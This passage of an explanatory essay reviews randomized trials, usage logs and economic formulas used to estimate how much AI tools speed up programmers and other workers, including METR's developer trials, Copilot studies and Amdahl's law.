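These averages leave out 15 of the 50 people without Copilot and 10 of the 45 with it. If slow programmers were the most likely to give up, the group without Copilot lost more of its slow members, and the true gain was larger than 2.26. But the difference in completion rates was small enough to be due to chance.

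The exercise is a bigger limitation. It was short, came with clear tests and involved no existing codebase. METR's researchers later objected that it is unlike most software development and probably resembles a lot of the code in the model's training data. Peng and colleagues didn't assess the code's quality beyond the twelve tests. Three of the four worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

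Other exercises of this kind have produced smaller gains. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence, includes a Google trial in which AI reduced the time per task by 21%, making work 1.27 times as fast. It also describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin, in which 52 software engineers used a programming library that was new to them. Those with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, which could have been chance. They also scored lower than the others on a quiz about the library afterwards (50% compared with 67%), a difference that timing alone would have missed.

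### Counting output at three companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues ran randomized trials with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. According to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, those who used the AI tool completed 26% more pull requests.

A company can randomize access to a tool, but it can't make everyone use it. Cui and colleagues therefore used an instrumental-variable estimate, because comparing users with non-users would reintroduce the bias that randomization removes. In its simplest form, this estimate divides the difference in output between the groups with and without access by the difference in the share of each group that used the tool. Suppose 60% of the developers with access use it, 10% of the others use it anyway, and the group with access completes 13% more pull requests. The estimated gain for a user is then 13%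 / (0.6 − 0.1), or 26%.

The number of builds, in which a developer compiles the code and checks that it works, rose by 38%, but the share that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points. For a developer whose success rate was 80% before, that would mean going from 20 failures in 100 builds to about 35 in 138 with the tool. Developers may have been accepting the tool's suggestions and running them to see whether they worked.

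Pull request counts can also rise without any increase in the work done. A developer who starts splitting one in every four pull requests into two will complete 25% more of them, almost the whole effect that Cui and colleagues found. Nothing in the published figures suggests that developers did this on such a scale, but the count alone can't rule it out.

More code can also create work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites activity records from 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted into May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster. These records aren't from a randomized trial, so other changes at the companies may have contributed.

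### Experienced developers on their own projects

METR's early-2025 trial avoided the problem of counting by defining each task before randomizing whether the developer could use AI on it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

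Each developer listed real issues to work on, such as bugs and new features, and split any that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each issue would take with AI and without it. Each issue was then assigned at random, with even odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. Developers recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes after another developer had reviewed the code.

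The developers completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Issues with AI allowed took 34% longer on average, but by chance these issues were also slightly harder, judging by forecasts the developers had made beforehand. After adjusting for this, Becker and colleagues estimated that AI increased completion time by 19%, so developers worked at 0.84 times their speed without AI. METR (2026) gives the confidence interval as 2% to 39% more time, so the trial is fairly good evidence of a slowdown but doesn't establish whether it was trivial or severe.

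Almost nobody had expected this result. The developers had forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%. Becker and colleagues also described the trial to 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts and offered to pay them for accurate forecasts. The economists predicted a 39% reduction and the machine-learning experts 38%. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them time, and estimated the reduction at 20%.

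### How permission to use AI could slow people down

Since the developers could always work without AI, those who lost time by having the option must have misjudged when it helped or valued something other than speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor after the trial. A person might reasonably accept a slightly longer task if it were easier, but this wouldn't explain why the developers thought they had been faster.

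Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it when it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well. The slowdown was larger on issues that they were more familiar with.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers reported that AI did worse in them.
- AI output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they did accept.
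- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how the project worked.

In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible on screen. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time, and waiting for it took 4%.

The evidence for ten other explanations was mixed or missing. One possibility is that developers did more than the issue required when they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour with it, but those who reported that their issues had grown in scope were slowed down less than the others. Some developers said they had used AI more than usual because they were in an experiment, but their slowdown was similar to everyone else's.

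The remaining six explanations fit the data poorly. For example, developers rarely broke the rule against using AI, and other ways of calculating the effect also gave a slowdown. But the evidence for any single cause is much weaker than the evidence for the overall slowdown, because 16 people are too few to compare subgroups reliably. Becker and colleagues call this whole analysis speculative.

### Felt and measured speed

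Developers in METR's trial believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, which would make them 1.25 times as fast as they were without it. Their measured speed was 0.84 times their speed without AI, so they had overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing every survey result by 1.5 might seem like a natural correction.

Participants in the Copilot trial instead underestimated their speedup. On average, they guessed that Copilot had made them 35% more productive, or 1.35 times as fast, when the measured figure was 2.26. By the same reasoning, survey results should be *multiplied* by about 1.7. How fast people feel they are working may depend on the task, their earlier expectations and how tiring the work is, but two trials aren't enough to show how.

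The developers in METR's trial could generally tell which issues would take longer. Their forecasts for individual issues had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without. But they could not tell whether AI would shorten an issue, which is harder to learn from experience because nobody does the same issue both with and without AI.

### What accounts for the differences

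The table converts the three main results into the same form.

| Trial | Work | Outcome | With AI, relative to without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One small exercise, new to everyone | Time to pass automatic tests | 2.26 times the speed |
| Cui and colleagues | Normal work at three companies | Number of pull requests | 1.26 times as many |
| Becker and colleagues | Issues in the developers' own projects | Time, including changes after review | 0.84 times the speed |

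Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between the Copilot and METR results. The confidence interval for the Copilot exercise ends at 21% less time, and METR's begins at 2% more time. Differences in the tools can't explain the gap either, since METR's developers had much better models than the freelancers in the 2022 Copilot exercise. Differences in the people or the work outweighed almost three years of progress in AI.

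Lack of practice with AI doesn't seem to be the main cause. The freelancers had watched a one-minute video about Copilot. Of METR's developers, 93% had used tools such as ChatGPT before and 44% had used Cursor. AI slowed those with Cursor experience about as much as the rest. METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, but the trial couldn't measure the effect of hundreds of hours of practice.

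The developers' familiarity with the code is a more convincing explanation, and the delegation calculation shows how it could reverse the result. Suppose an AI tool gets a fix right half the time, and instructing it and checking its work takes 20 minutes. A maintainer who could make the fix herself in 30 minutes would spend an expected 20 + 0.5 × 30, or 35 minutes, with the tool, which is 17% more than without it. A newcomer who would need three hours alone would spend an expected 20 + 0.5 × 180, or 110 minutes, which is 39% less. Even if he took an hour to instruct the tool and check its work, he would still save half an hour on average.

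Less experienced developers gained more in the Copilot exercise and the company trials, but more experienced ones gained more in Google's trial. These results may conflict because general experience is different from familiarity with a project. An experienced developer who is new to a codebase may have as much trouble finding things as any other newcomer, but still be good at spotting mistakes in the AI's code.

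The choice of outcome probably explains some of the difference as well. If METR had counted lines of code, AI would have looked like a success. The developers in METR's trial also had to write code that could pass review on projects with high standards, while the freelancers could stop as soon as their tests passed.

Because the trials differ in so many ways, nobody can say how much each difference contributed to their different results. A better test would give the same developers the same tools, randomize whether they can use AI on tasks in both their own project and an unfamiliar one, and have reviewers apply the same standard to each. Becker and colleagues warn against applying their result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where they think large speed-ups are possible. A forecaster shouldn't use either 0.84 or 2.26 as the general effect of AI on programmers.

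### A newer model against an older one

METR repeated its trial in late 2025, but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR's November 2026 pilot avoided this problem by letting everyone use AI and randomizing only whether they used Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6.

The pilot's task was to speed up a fine-tuning script. Participants could always try to make the script a little faster, so the task had no completion time to measure. The 1.8-fold speed-up instead refers to how soon people with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour result.

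The measured speed-up from a newer model depends on the level of performance chosen for the comparison. In an invented example, people with the older model cut a script's running time by 30% after two hours and by 50% after eight. People with the newer model reach the same levels after 1.5 and 4.4 hours, so the speed-up is 1.33 at the lower level and 1.8 at the higher one. It cannot be measured at a level that the older model's users never reach.

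Converting the pilot's figure into an uplift over working without AI also requires knowing how much Opus 4.6 helps. If Opus 4.6 makes people 1.5 times as fast on this task as they would be without AI, then Fable 5 makes them 1.5 × 1.8, or 2.7, times as fast. If Opus 4.6 makes no difference, the figure for Fable 5 is 1.8. A series of such trials could track improvement from model to model, but at least one would need a group without AI to establish the starting point.

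Making a script faster is also a favorable task for agents, since they can measure every attempt and keep the best. Opus 4.6 had done unusually well on similar problems in METR's earlier tests, so it may have been harder to beat here than it would be on other research. There was only one task, so adding participants wouldn't show how much the speed-up varies between tasks.

A recent field study found a much smaller difference between models. A US export-control order made Fable 5 unavailable for about two and a half weeks in June 2026, and many developers had to go back to an older model, mostly Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard found that the switch barely changed how much of the developers' work got merged, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), which describes Hua's paper.

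This doesn't contradict the pilot. The two studies compare different pairs of models, since Opus 4.8 is later than Opus 4.6. The amount of merged work also depends on reviewers' time, which didn't change with the model, and developers may have postponed their hardest tasks until Fable 5 came back. Because Hua's study wasn't randomized, other changes during those weeks may also have affected the result.

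### Novices in a biology laboratory

A trial in biology shows that a large benefit from AI on computer-based tasks can fail to carry over to physical work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology questions from about 5% to over 17%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI also helps novices carry out laboratory procedures. The trial randomized 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Participants worked in a laboratory for eight weeks without human guidance.

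Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by three quarters. People with AI did get further through the steps of most tasks. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that pooled the tasks. It estimated that people with AI were 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

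### What a trial designer has to choose

The biology trial shows how much a task's difficulty affects the number of participants needed. If only 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. If a third succeed without AI, about 30 in each group are enough. But a designer who picks easier tasks to keep the trial small learns less about the hard ones, which may be the ones that matter.

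Fixed tasks make results easy to compare, because everyone does the same work and a later trial can repeat it with a new model. They also prevent participants from holding back tasks that they would hate to do without AI. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials, and standard libraries of tasks were among the solutions they found. But participants are new to the work in a fixed task. If familiarity explains much of METR's slowdown, fixed tasks will tend to overstate how much AI helps people in jobs they know well.

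Trials that use developers' own tasks include the real codebase, the unwritten conventions and the reviewers. But each developer does different work, so these trials need many tasks to average out the differences, and nobody can repeat them exactly. Splitting the work into issues of two hours or less, as METR's developers did, also leaves out long projects and meetings.

A trial can randomize tasks or people. Randomizing tasks gives much more precise results from a small group, because each developer serves as their own comparison. Suppose 16 developers complete 246 tasks, AI has no effect, and typical times differ by a factor of about 1.5 between developers and about 2 between one developer's tasks. If the trial randomly assigns AI to half the tasks, 95% of such trials will produce estimates between 16% less time and 19% more time with AI. If it randomly assigns AI to eight of the developers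 for all their tasks, the range widens to between 35% less and 54% more.

Randomizing people can capture effects that comparing single tasks misses. Someone who has AI for three months can learn to use it, reorganize their week and take on different work. METR's trial fixed the tasks in advance, so its result is closer to uplift on old tasks than to uplift in value. METR notes that randomizing people also makes it harder to recruit those who rely most on AI, since anyone assigned to the group without AI has to give it up for every task.

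A study could avoid asking anyone to give up AI by having experts estimate how long the tasks would take without it. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes comparing these estimates with the times of engineers using the latest AI. With 50 tasks of about an hour each, this would cost roughly $10,000 per new model, and perhaps ten times as much for specialists in a field such as AI research. But if an expert guesses 80 hours for a task that would really take 40, the apparent uplift doubles. That error cancels out when comparing two models on the same tasks, so the method is better suited to tracking change than to measuring total uplift.

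A trial's result also depends on whether it measures time or quality. In *AI and the future of work* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a pilot it ran on common workplace tasks. According to Downes's (2026) summary, AI improved quality in two of the four types of task, improved speed in a third, and made no observable difference in the fourth. A trial that measured only time would have found a benefit in just one type.

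Speed and quality can also both improve on the tasks in a trial without improving on other work. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* describes a 2023 trial with 758 consultants. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants with AI finished 25% faster and did better work. On a task beyond the model's abilities, they did 19 percentage points worse than those without it. Whether a trial's result applies to research therefore depends partly on whether the trial included work that the AI was likely to get wrong.

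One solution is to hold quality fixed and measure time, as METR did by including the work needed after review. Another is to fix the time and score the result. The November pilot combined the two by converting a difference in performance into hours, which is possible only when everyone's work is scored on the same scale. Expert judges would have to provide such scores for a research plan or a decision to stop a project.

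Even the time a task takes has become harder to measure. In METR's late-2025 repeat, some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and then had difficulty saying how long each task had taken. Researchers could avoid dividing up people's hours by comparing everything each person finishes in a month, but they would then have to randomize people rather than tasks and judge how much different kinds of work are worth.

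## Correcting for which tasks and people get measured

A randomized trial makes the tasks done with AI comparable to the tasks done without it, but it includes only the tasks that participating developers submit. The trial understates uplift if AI would have helped more with the omitted work than with the submitted tasks, and overstates it if AI would have helped less. Surveys and usage records also omit work, though not the same work.

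A weighted average gives the size of the error. Let m be the time saving on the work a study measures, u the saving on the work it misses, and w the missing share of all work, counted in the hours it would take without AI. Then:

- true saving = (1 − w) × m + w × u
- bias = m − true saving = w × (m − u)

Suppose a study covers 80% of a team's work and finds a saving of 20%. If AI saves 50% on the rest, the true saving is 26% and the study's figure is 6 points too low. If AI saves nothing on the rest, the true saving is 16% and the figure is 4 points too high. To find the direction of the bias, you only have to judge whether AI saves more or less on the unmeasured work than on the measured work. The size of the bias is much harder to estimate, because it depends on the unmeasured work's share of the total and the saving on that work, and the study measured neither.

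### METR's second trial

In August 2025 METR began to repeat its trial from earlier that year, in which AI had slowed down experienced open-source developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports new data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part before. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. As before, developers described each task in advance, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for it.

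| Developers | Time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed relative to working without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 returning | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| 47 new | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Both intervals include zero effect. Only 10 of the original 16 developers returned, and they worked on different tasks, so their 18% decrease in time is not directly comparable with the original 19% increase. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls these data only very weak evidence of how much more.

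### Who and what went missing

METR distrusts the results mainly because a growing share of developers refused to take part, saying they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. They refused even though the trial paid $50 an hour and let them choose their tasks. The trial therefore lacks the developers who expect the most from AI.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. If those estimates are right, AI saves 90% of the time on such issues, and including a few of them could change the average time saved considerably.

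The 30% to 50% figure is a share of developers, not of work. If 40% of developers each withheld a quarter of their work, only 10% of the group's work would be missing. METR believes the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

Developers also left some tasks unfinished after randomization. Some were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If people tend to abandon the longest tasks, the measured average time without AI is too short, and AI looks less useful than it is.

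The first trial had paid $150 an hour. METR thinks the lower rate contributed to the refusals, but less than developers' rising expectations of AI did. A lower rate may also put off busy people for reasons unrelated to AI, and nobody knows whether AI would have helped those people more or less than average.

Task times are hard to measure for developers who ran several agents at once, and the direction of the error is also unclear. A developer who starts an agent and turns to another job might report the whole wait as time spent on the task, which makes AI look slow, or might report only the minutes spent typing instructions and forget the time it took to get back into the task, which makes AI look fast. The trial's design probably underestimates AI's benefit here, because developers worked through the trial's issues one at a time and the results can't capture the gain from doing several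 in parallel.

Taking these problems together, METR considers the measured speed-up a likely lower bound for these developers.

### Whether developers can tell where AI helps

Withholding the tasks on which developers expect AI to help most biases the estimate only if their expectations are roughly right. In the first trial, developers could not predict which issues AI would help them finish faster. If that were still true, AI would speed up the withheld tasks about as much as the others, and leaving them out would bias the estimate little.

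*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses METR's published data to examine how AI's effect varied across tasks and developers. TFD estimates that AI reduced working time by 6% across all tasks. Before randomization, developers had forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The estimated reduction was 12% on tasks where they expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer, and the largest was 25%.

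Developers' expectations therefore seem to contain some information, which supports METR's view of the direction of the bias. But the evidence is weak, because TFD gives no confidence intervals for these differences and its one-hour cutoff was chosen partly because it made the gap larger.

TFD then made a rough adjustment by assuming that the data missed half of all tasks and half of all developers, and that the missing ones resembled the most favorable cases in the data. This raised the estimated time saving to about 20%, or a speed-up of 1.25 times. TFD chose values that lean towards a high speed-up and does not offer the result as a best guess. Even so, the estimate could be too low, because tasks like the 20-hour issue that AI finishes in 2 hours may hardly appear in the data.

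### A hypothetical correction

Correcting for withheld tasks requires guesses. Suppose the new developers, who saved 4% of their time on the tasks they submitted, withheld 30% of their work, and AI would have cut the time for that work by 75%. Out of every 100 hours of work without AI, the 70 hours they submitted would take 67.2 hours with AI, and the 30 hours they withheld would take 7.5. The total would be 74.7 hours, a saving of about 25%, which means developers would work 1.34 times as fast.

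The table shows the speed-up for other guesses. The 12% column shows the speed-up if the withheld tasks are no different from those in TFD's more favorable group.

| Share of work withheld | AI saves 12% on it | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| 30% | 1.07 | 1.22 | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| 50% | 1.09 | 1.37 | 1.65 | 1.89 |

If no work were withheld, the figure would be 1.04, so the correction could account for anywhere from almost none to most of the final estimate. The trial's statistical uncertainty affects the result less than the guesses do. If the guesses of 30% and 75% are right, the confidence interval for new developers gives a range of 1.19 to 1.49.

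Developers' own accounts are the main evidence for the high savings, and people in the first trial badly overestimated how much AI helped them. If the issue that supposedly takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI really takes 12 and 4, AI saves 67% of the time rather than 90%.

The withheld share also needs to be measured as a share of hours without AI. In the example, AI speeds up the withheld work so much that it makes up 30% of the hours without AI but only 10% of the hours with it (7.5 out of 74.7). Someone who measured how developers spend their time now and used the resulting 10% in the table would get 1.12 instead of 1.34.

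A future trial could replace some of this guesswork with data. Developers could list everything they plan to work on, including the tasks they refuse to submit, which would show how much is missing. The researchers could then pick a few of the refused tasks at random and pay developers enough extra to do them without AI. METR is considering a simpler approach of shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer people and tasks drop out.

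### What people bring to a chatbot

Usage records have the opposite gap, since they contain only the work that people chose to give to AI. In 2025, Anthropic sampled 100,000 conversations from its chatbot to estimate the effect of its models on the US economy. It had Claude estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it had taken with AI. By its estimates, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%, making people about five times as fast.

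To get from conversations to the economy, Anthropic matched them to the O\*NET list of job tasks. As METR summarizes the calculation, people regularly use Claude for about 11% of these tasks, weighted by wages, so the gain in productivity is:

0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177

METR puts this at around 17%. Anthropic assumes that it takes ten years for everyone to adopt AI, so the gain adds about 1.8% a year to productivity over that period. The formula assumes that people keep spending 11% of their time on these tasks and so complete five times as many. If they completed only as many as before, the tasks would take 2.2 hours out of every 100 instead of 11, and people would work only 1.10 times as fast overall.

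METR objects that the 11% covers whole categories of work, while the 80% comes from particular requests within them. A category such as translating documents includes both routine paragraphs and delicate contracts, and a translator may give Claude the paragraphs and keep the contracts. If the fivefold speed-up applies to half of the time in each category, the gain falls to about 9%. If it applies to a fifth, the gain is 3.5%. METR doesn't estimate the actual fraction, but it points out that a huge speed-up on the observed requests is compatible with almost no uplift in value.

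*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found more than 3,000 different work tasks in Claude conversations from November 2025, but the ten most common made up 24% of the sample. People may favor these tasks because AI is good at them, but the pattern also reflects who uses Claude, since about a third of conversations were about computing and mathematics.

Anthropic lists selection and the time people spend outside the chat among the limitations of its estimate. At an 80% saving, the average task takes about 17 minutes instead of 84. If the person spends another 17 minutes checking and fixing the result, the saving is 60%, and the gain for the economy drops from 17% to 10%.

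The original estimate also ignored failures. According to The Decoder, Anthropic later lowered its figure from 1.8 percentage points a year to between 1.0 and 1.2 after accounting for how often Claude succeeds. But success rates in usage records also depend on which tasks people choose to bring. Anthropic estimated that success in its chatbot would stay at or above 50% for tasks of up to about 19 hours of human work, whereas the longest time horizon METR had measured by the start of 2026 was under 5 hours. Anthropic's researchers point out that people in a chat can correct the model as it works. Another likely reason for the gap is that few people bring a chatbot a two-day task unless they have reason to think it will work.

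Some parts of the method lower the estimate. Anthropic assumed no gain on tasks missing from its sample, which covered only its own chatbot and so left out coding agents and other companies' models. METR still thinks the 17% is probably too high for the models of the time.

### 5,305 coding transcripts

Transcripts from coding agents give a more detailed record of work, but the same kind of selection affects them. METR analyzed 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced with Claude Code in January 2026. It measured time with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message, counting each window once even if the person was running several sessions. A language model used a condensed version of each transcript to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful part of the result without AI. The ratio of estimated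 time without AI to time with AI ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

METR treats these ratios as a soft upper bound on uplift, partly because people don't use Claude Code for everything. In its example, a researcher spends four hours coding with the agent and four hours in meetings. If the coding would have taken four times as long without AI, the whole day would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours instead of 8, a factor of 2.5.

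Some of the coding would also not have been done without AI. METR looked at eight pull requests from one staff member, and such work made up about 47% of the time they were estimated to take without AI. If the researcher in the example had the same share and the extra work were worthless, only 8.5 of the 16 hours would count, and the factor for the day would be 12.5/8, or 1.56. Extra work is seldom completely worthless, so the gain in value would probably be between 1.56 and 2.5.

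The language model's estimates also tended to be too long. METR compared them with 34 estimates by its staff, and they were typically within a factor of 2 to 3 but more often above than below. The model counted a task as successful if the person left without complaining, and because it processed each transcript separately, it could miss work that someone undid in a later session. Several staff members also estimated their own time savings, and all of them gave lower figures than the transcript-based estimates. People have tended to overestimate how much time AI saves them, so estimates higher than their own are probably too high.

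The bound could be too low because AI may help even more with work outside these transcripts, although METR thinks this unlikely for its own staff. The person with the highest ratio also ran the most agents in parallel, averaging at least 2.3 main agents at a time, compared with 1.5 or fewer for everyone else. The high ratio could reflect a real gain of the kind that METR's trial missed, or this person may have done more work of lower value.

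Combining the trial and the transcripts into a range of 1.04 to 13 would be a mistake, because the trial covers open-source developers from August 2025 onward and the transcripts cover seven people at one research organization in January 2026. To get a lower and upper bound, researchers would have to use both methods on the same people in the same months. METR suggests this kind of comparison to test the transcript method.

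### The direction of each bias

Enthusiasm for AI can bias a study's results in either direction. People who are enthusiastic about AI stay out of trials that might forbid them to use it, but they are probably more willing to answer surveys about it. Few of the technical workers whom METR (2026) emailed answered its survey, even though it paid most participants an average of $200. METR's own staff responded at a far higher rate and gave lower estimates of AI's value, which would make sense if respondents elsewhere were unusually enthusiastic.

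Selection also affects the test results at the start of the chain. METR's *Research Update* (2025), which compared automatic tests with human review, used only issues for which the original programmer had written tests. It notes that such issues may be more clearly defined than most, which would make them easier for an agent. ErnestScribbler found that time horizons, by contrast, come out too short when researchers drop the people who failed a task.

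One way to avoid the bias from delegated tasks is to record all of a team's work, whether or not anyone used AI for it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analyzes 300 million events at 718 firms, including code changes, issues and calendar entries. It compares firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times and finds that output rose by less than coding productivity did. This comparison can still be biased, because the firms chose when to adopt the tools. If a firm adopts them just as it starts to grow for other reasons, AI will look more effective than it is.

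| What gets measured | What is missing | Likely direction | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks that a program can check | Work that needs human judgment | Agents' success too high | Draw tasks from all real work and have experts grade them |
| Human times from successful attempts | People who gave up or failed | Time horizons too short | Count a failed attempt as taking at least as long as the person spent on it |
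| Volunteers for a survey about AI | People with little interest in AI | Uplift too high | Survey everyone in an organization, and pay extra to reach those who don't reply |
| Volunteers for a trial that can forbid AI, and the tasks they submit | People and tasks that depend most on AI | Uplift too low | Pay more, list the withheld tasks, or give everyone AI and compare models |
| Tasks that people delegate to AI | Tasks they keep for themselves | Uplift too high | Record all work before and after people get AI |

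## From faster tasks to a whole job

How much more a person achieves with AI depends on how much it speeds up certain tasks, how much of the job those tasks make up, and what the person does with the time saved. Even an unbiased estimate of the speed-up on those tasks therefore isn't enough to calculate the overall gain. Several formulas combine these quantities, and their results can differ more than tenfold when the speed-up is large.

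### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that can run at the same time, so the other parts soon take up most of the running time. The same arithmetic applies to a job. Suppose a share b of someone's working time goes to tasks that AI makes g times as fast. Work that used to take one hour now takes (1 − b) hours for the unaffected tasks plus b/g hours for the rest. The uplift U is the old time divided by the new time:

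U = 1 / ((1 − b) + b/g)

For the researcher in the invented week, who spends 16 of her 40 hours coding, b is 0.4. Coding five times as fast gives her an uplift of 1.47, and coding fifty times as fast gives 1.64. Since b/g can't fall below zero, uplift can't exceed 1/(1 − b), which is why hers is limited to about 1.7. The limit is 5 when b is 0.8, 10 when b is 0.9 and 20 when b is 0.95. Once AI does its share of a job almost instantly, speeding it up further adds very little, but giving it half of the remaining work can nearly double a person's output.

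Amdahl's law assumes that the unaffected tasks take as long as before, which may be optimistic. Suppose the researcher's coding time falls from 16 hours to 2, but she spends 4 extra hours reviewing the agent's code. The work that used to fill her 40-hour week then takes 30 hours rather than 26, and her uplift is 1.33 instead of 1.54. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as quickly as its model Claude writes it.

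The law also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks, so it gives the uplift on the tasks they did before AI. A formula for uplift in value has to allow for people doing more of the tasks that AI has made faster.

### When people shift their time

The simplest formula of this kind is the Cobb-Douglas function, which Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas used in 1928 to describe American manufacturing. It assumes that 1% more code always raises the value of a person's work by b%, and 1% more of everything else raises it by (1 − b)%. With c for the amount of code and o for the amount of other work, value is:

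Y = c^b × o^(1−b)

METR's formula for documents and pull requests, the square root of their product, is the case where b is one half. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, a person does best by always spending the share b of her time on coding, however fast it becomes. If coding speeds up by a factor of g, she therefore produces g times as much code and the same amount of other work, and her uplift is:

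U = g^b

For the researcher, coding five times as fast now gives an uplift of 5^0.4, or 1.90, compared with 1.47 under Amdahl's law.

The general formula adds the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more code makes up for less of other work. If coding becomes 1% faster, a person who divides her time well will produce σ% more code relative to other work. The formula follows in four steps:

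1. When coding becomes g times as fast, the ratio of code to other work grows by a factor of g^σ.
2. Each piece of code takes only 1/g of the time it used to, so the ratio of coding hours to other hours changes by a factor of g^σ/g, which is g^(σ−1).
3. A small further speed-up raises value in proportion to the time she now spends coding. If she codes for 40% of her week, making coding 1% faster is worth 0.4%.
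4. Adding up these small gains as coding speed rises from 1 to g gives the total:

U = [(1 − b) + b × g^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0, the mix of work never changes and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches g^b. If code and other work are perfect substitutes, σ is infinite and the researcher should spend the whole week coding, so her uplift is g. The table gives her uplift when coding took 40% of her time before AI.

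| Elasticity | Coding 2 times as fast | 5 times | 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl) | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.64 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.65 | 2.32 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.32 | 1.90 | 4.78 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 2.60 | 20.6 |

For a modest speed-up, the elasticity makes little difference. At fifty times, nobody can say much about her uplift without knowing it.

As Cunningham explains, one can work out the elasticity from how people divide their time before and after they get AI. Suppose the researcher's coding becomes five times as fast. If it then takes 23% of her week instead of 40%, the elasticity is 0.5 and her uplift is 1.65. If it still takes 40%, the elasticity is 1 and her uplift is 1.90. This method works only if she divides her time in the way that produces the most value.

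Cunningham also warns against assuming that the elasticity stays the same when the change is very large. If gold became slightly cheaper, few people would use it in place of steel, but more might if its price fell by 99%. Similarly, how a researcher responded when coding became twice as fast may not show how she would respond if it became fifty times as fast.

### Jobs whose parts must all go right

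In some jobs, one bad part spoils the whole result. The economist Michael Kremer described such work in 1993 and named his theory after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In his model, the value of the result depends on the quality of each part multiplied together, so excellent work on nine parts can't make up for failure on the tenth.

Suppose a job has ten parts, and a worker takes four hours to do each one and never makes a mistake. AI does a part instantly but gets it right only 90% of the time, and nobody can tell whether the result works until the whole job is done. If AI does k of the ten parts, the worker can make 10/(10 − k) attempts in a 40-hour week, and a fraction 0.9^k of them will work.

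| Parts done by AI | Attempts a week | Share that work | Working results a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 90% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 59% | 1.18 |
| 8 | 5 | 43% | 2.15 |
| 9 | 10 | 39% | 3.87 |

Automating the first part gains her nothing, because the errors cancel out the time saved. With half of the job automated, she produces only 18% more. But automating the ninth part raises her output by 80%, and once the tenth is automated, her time no longer limits the number of attempts.

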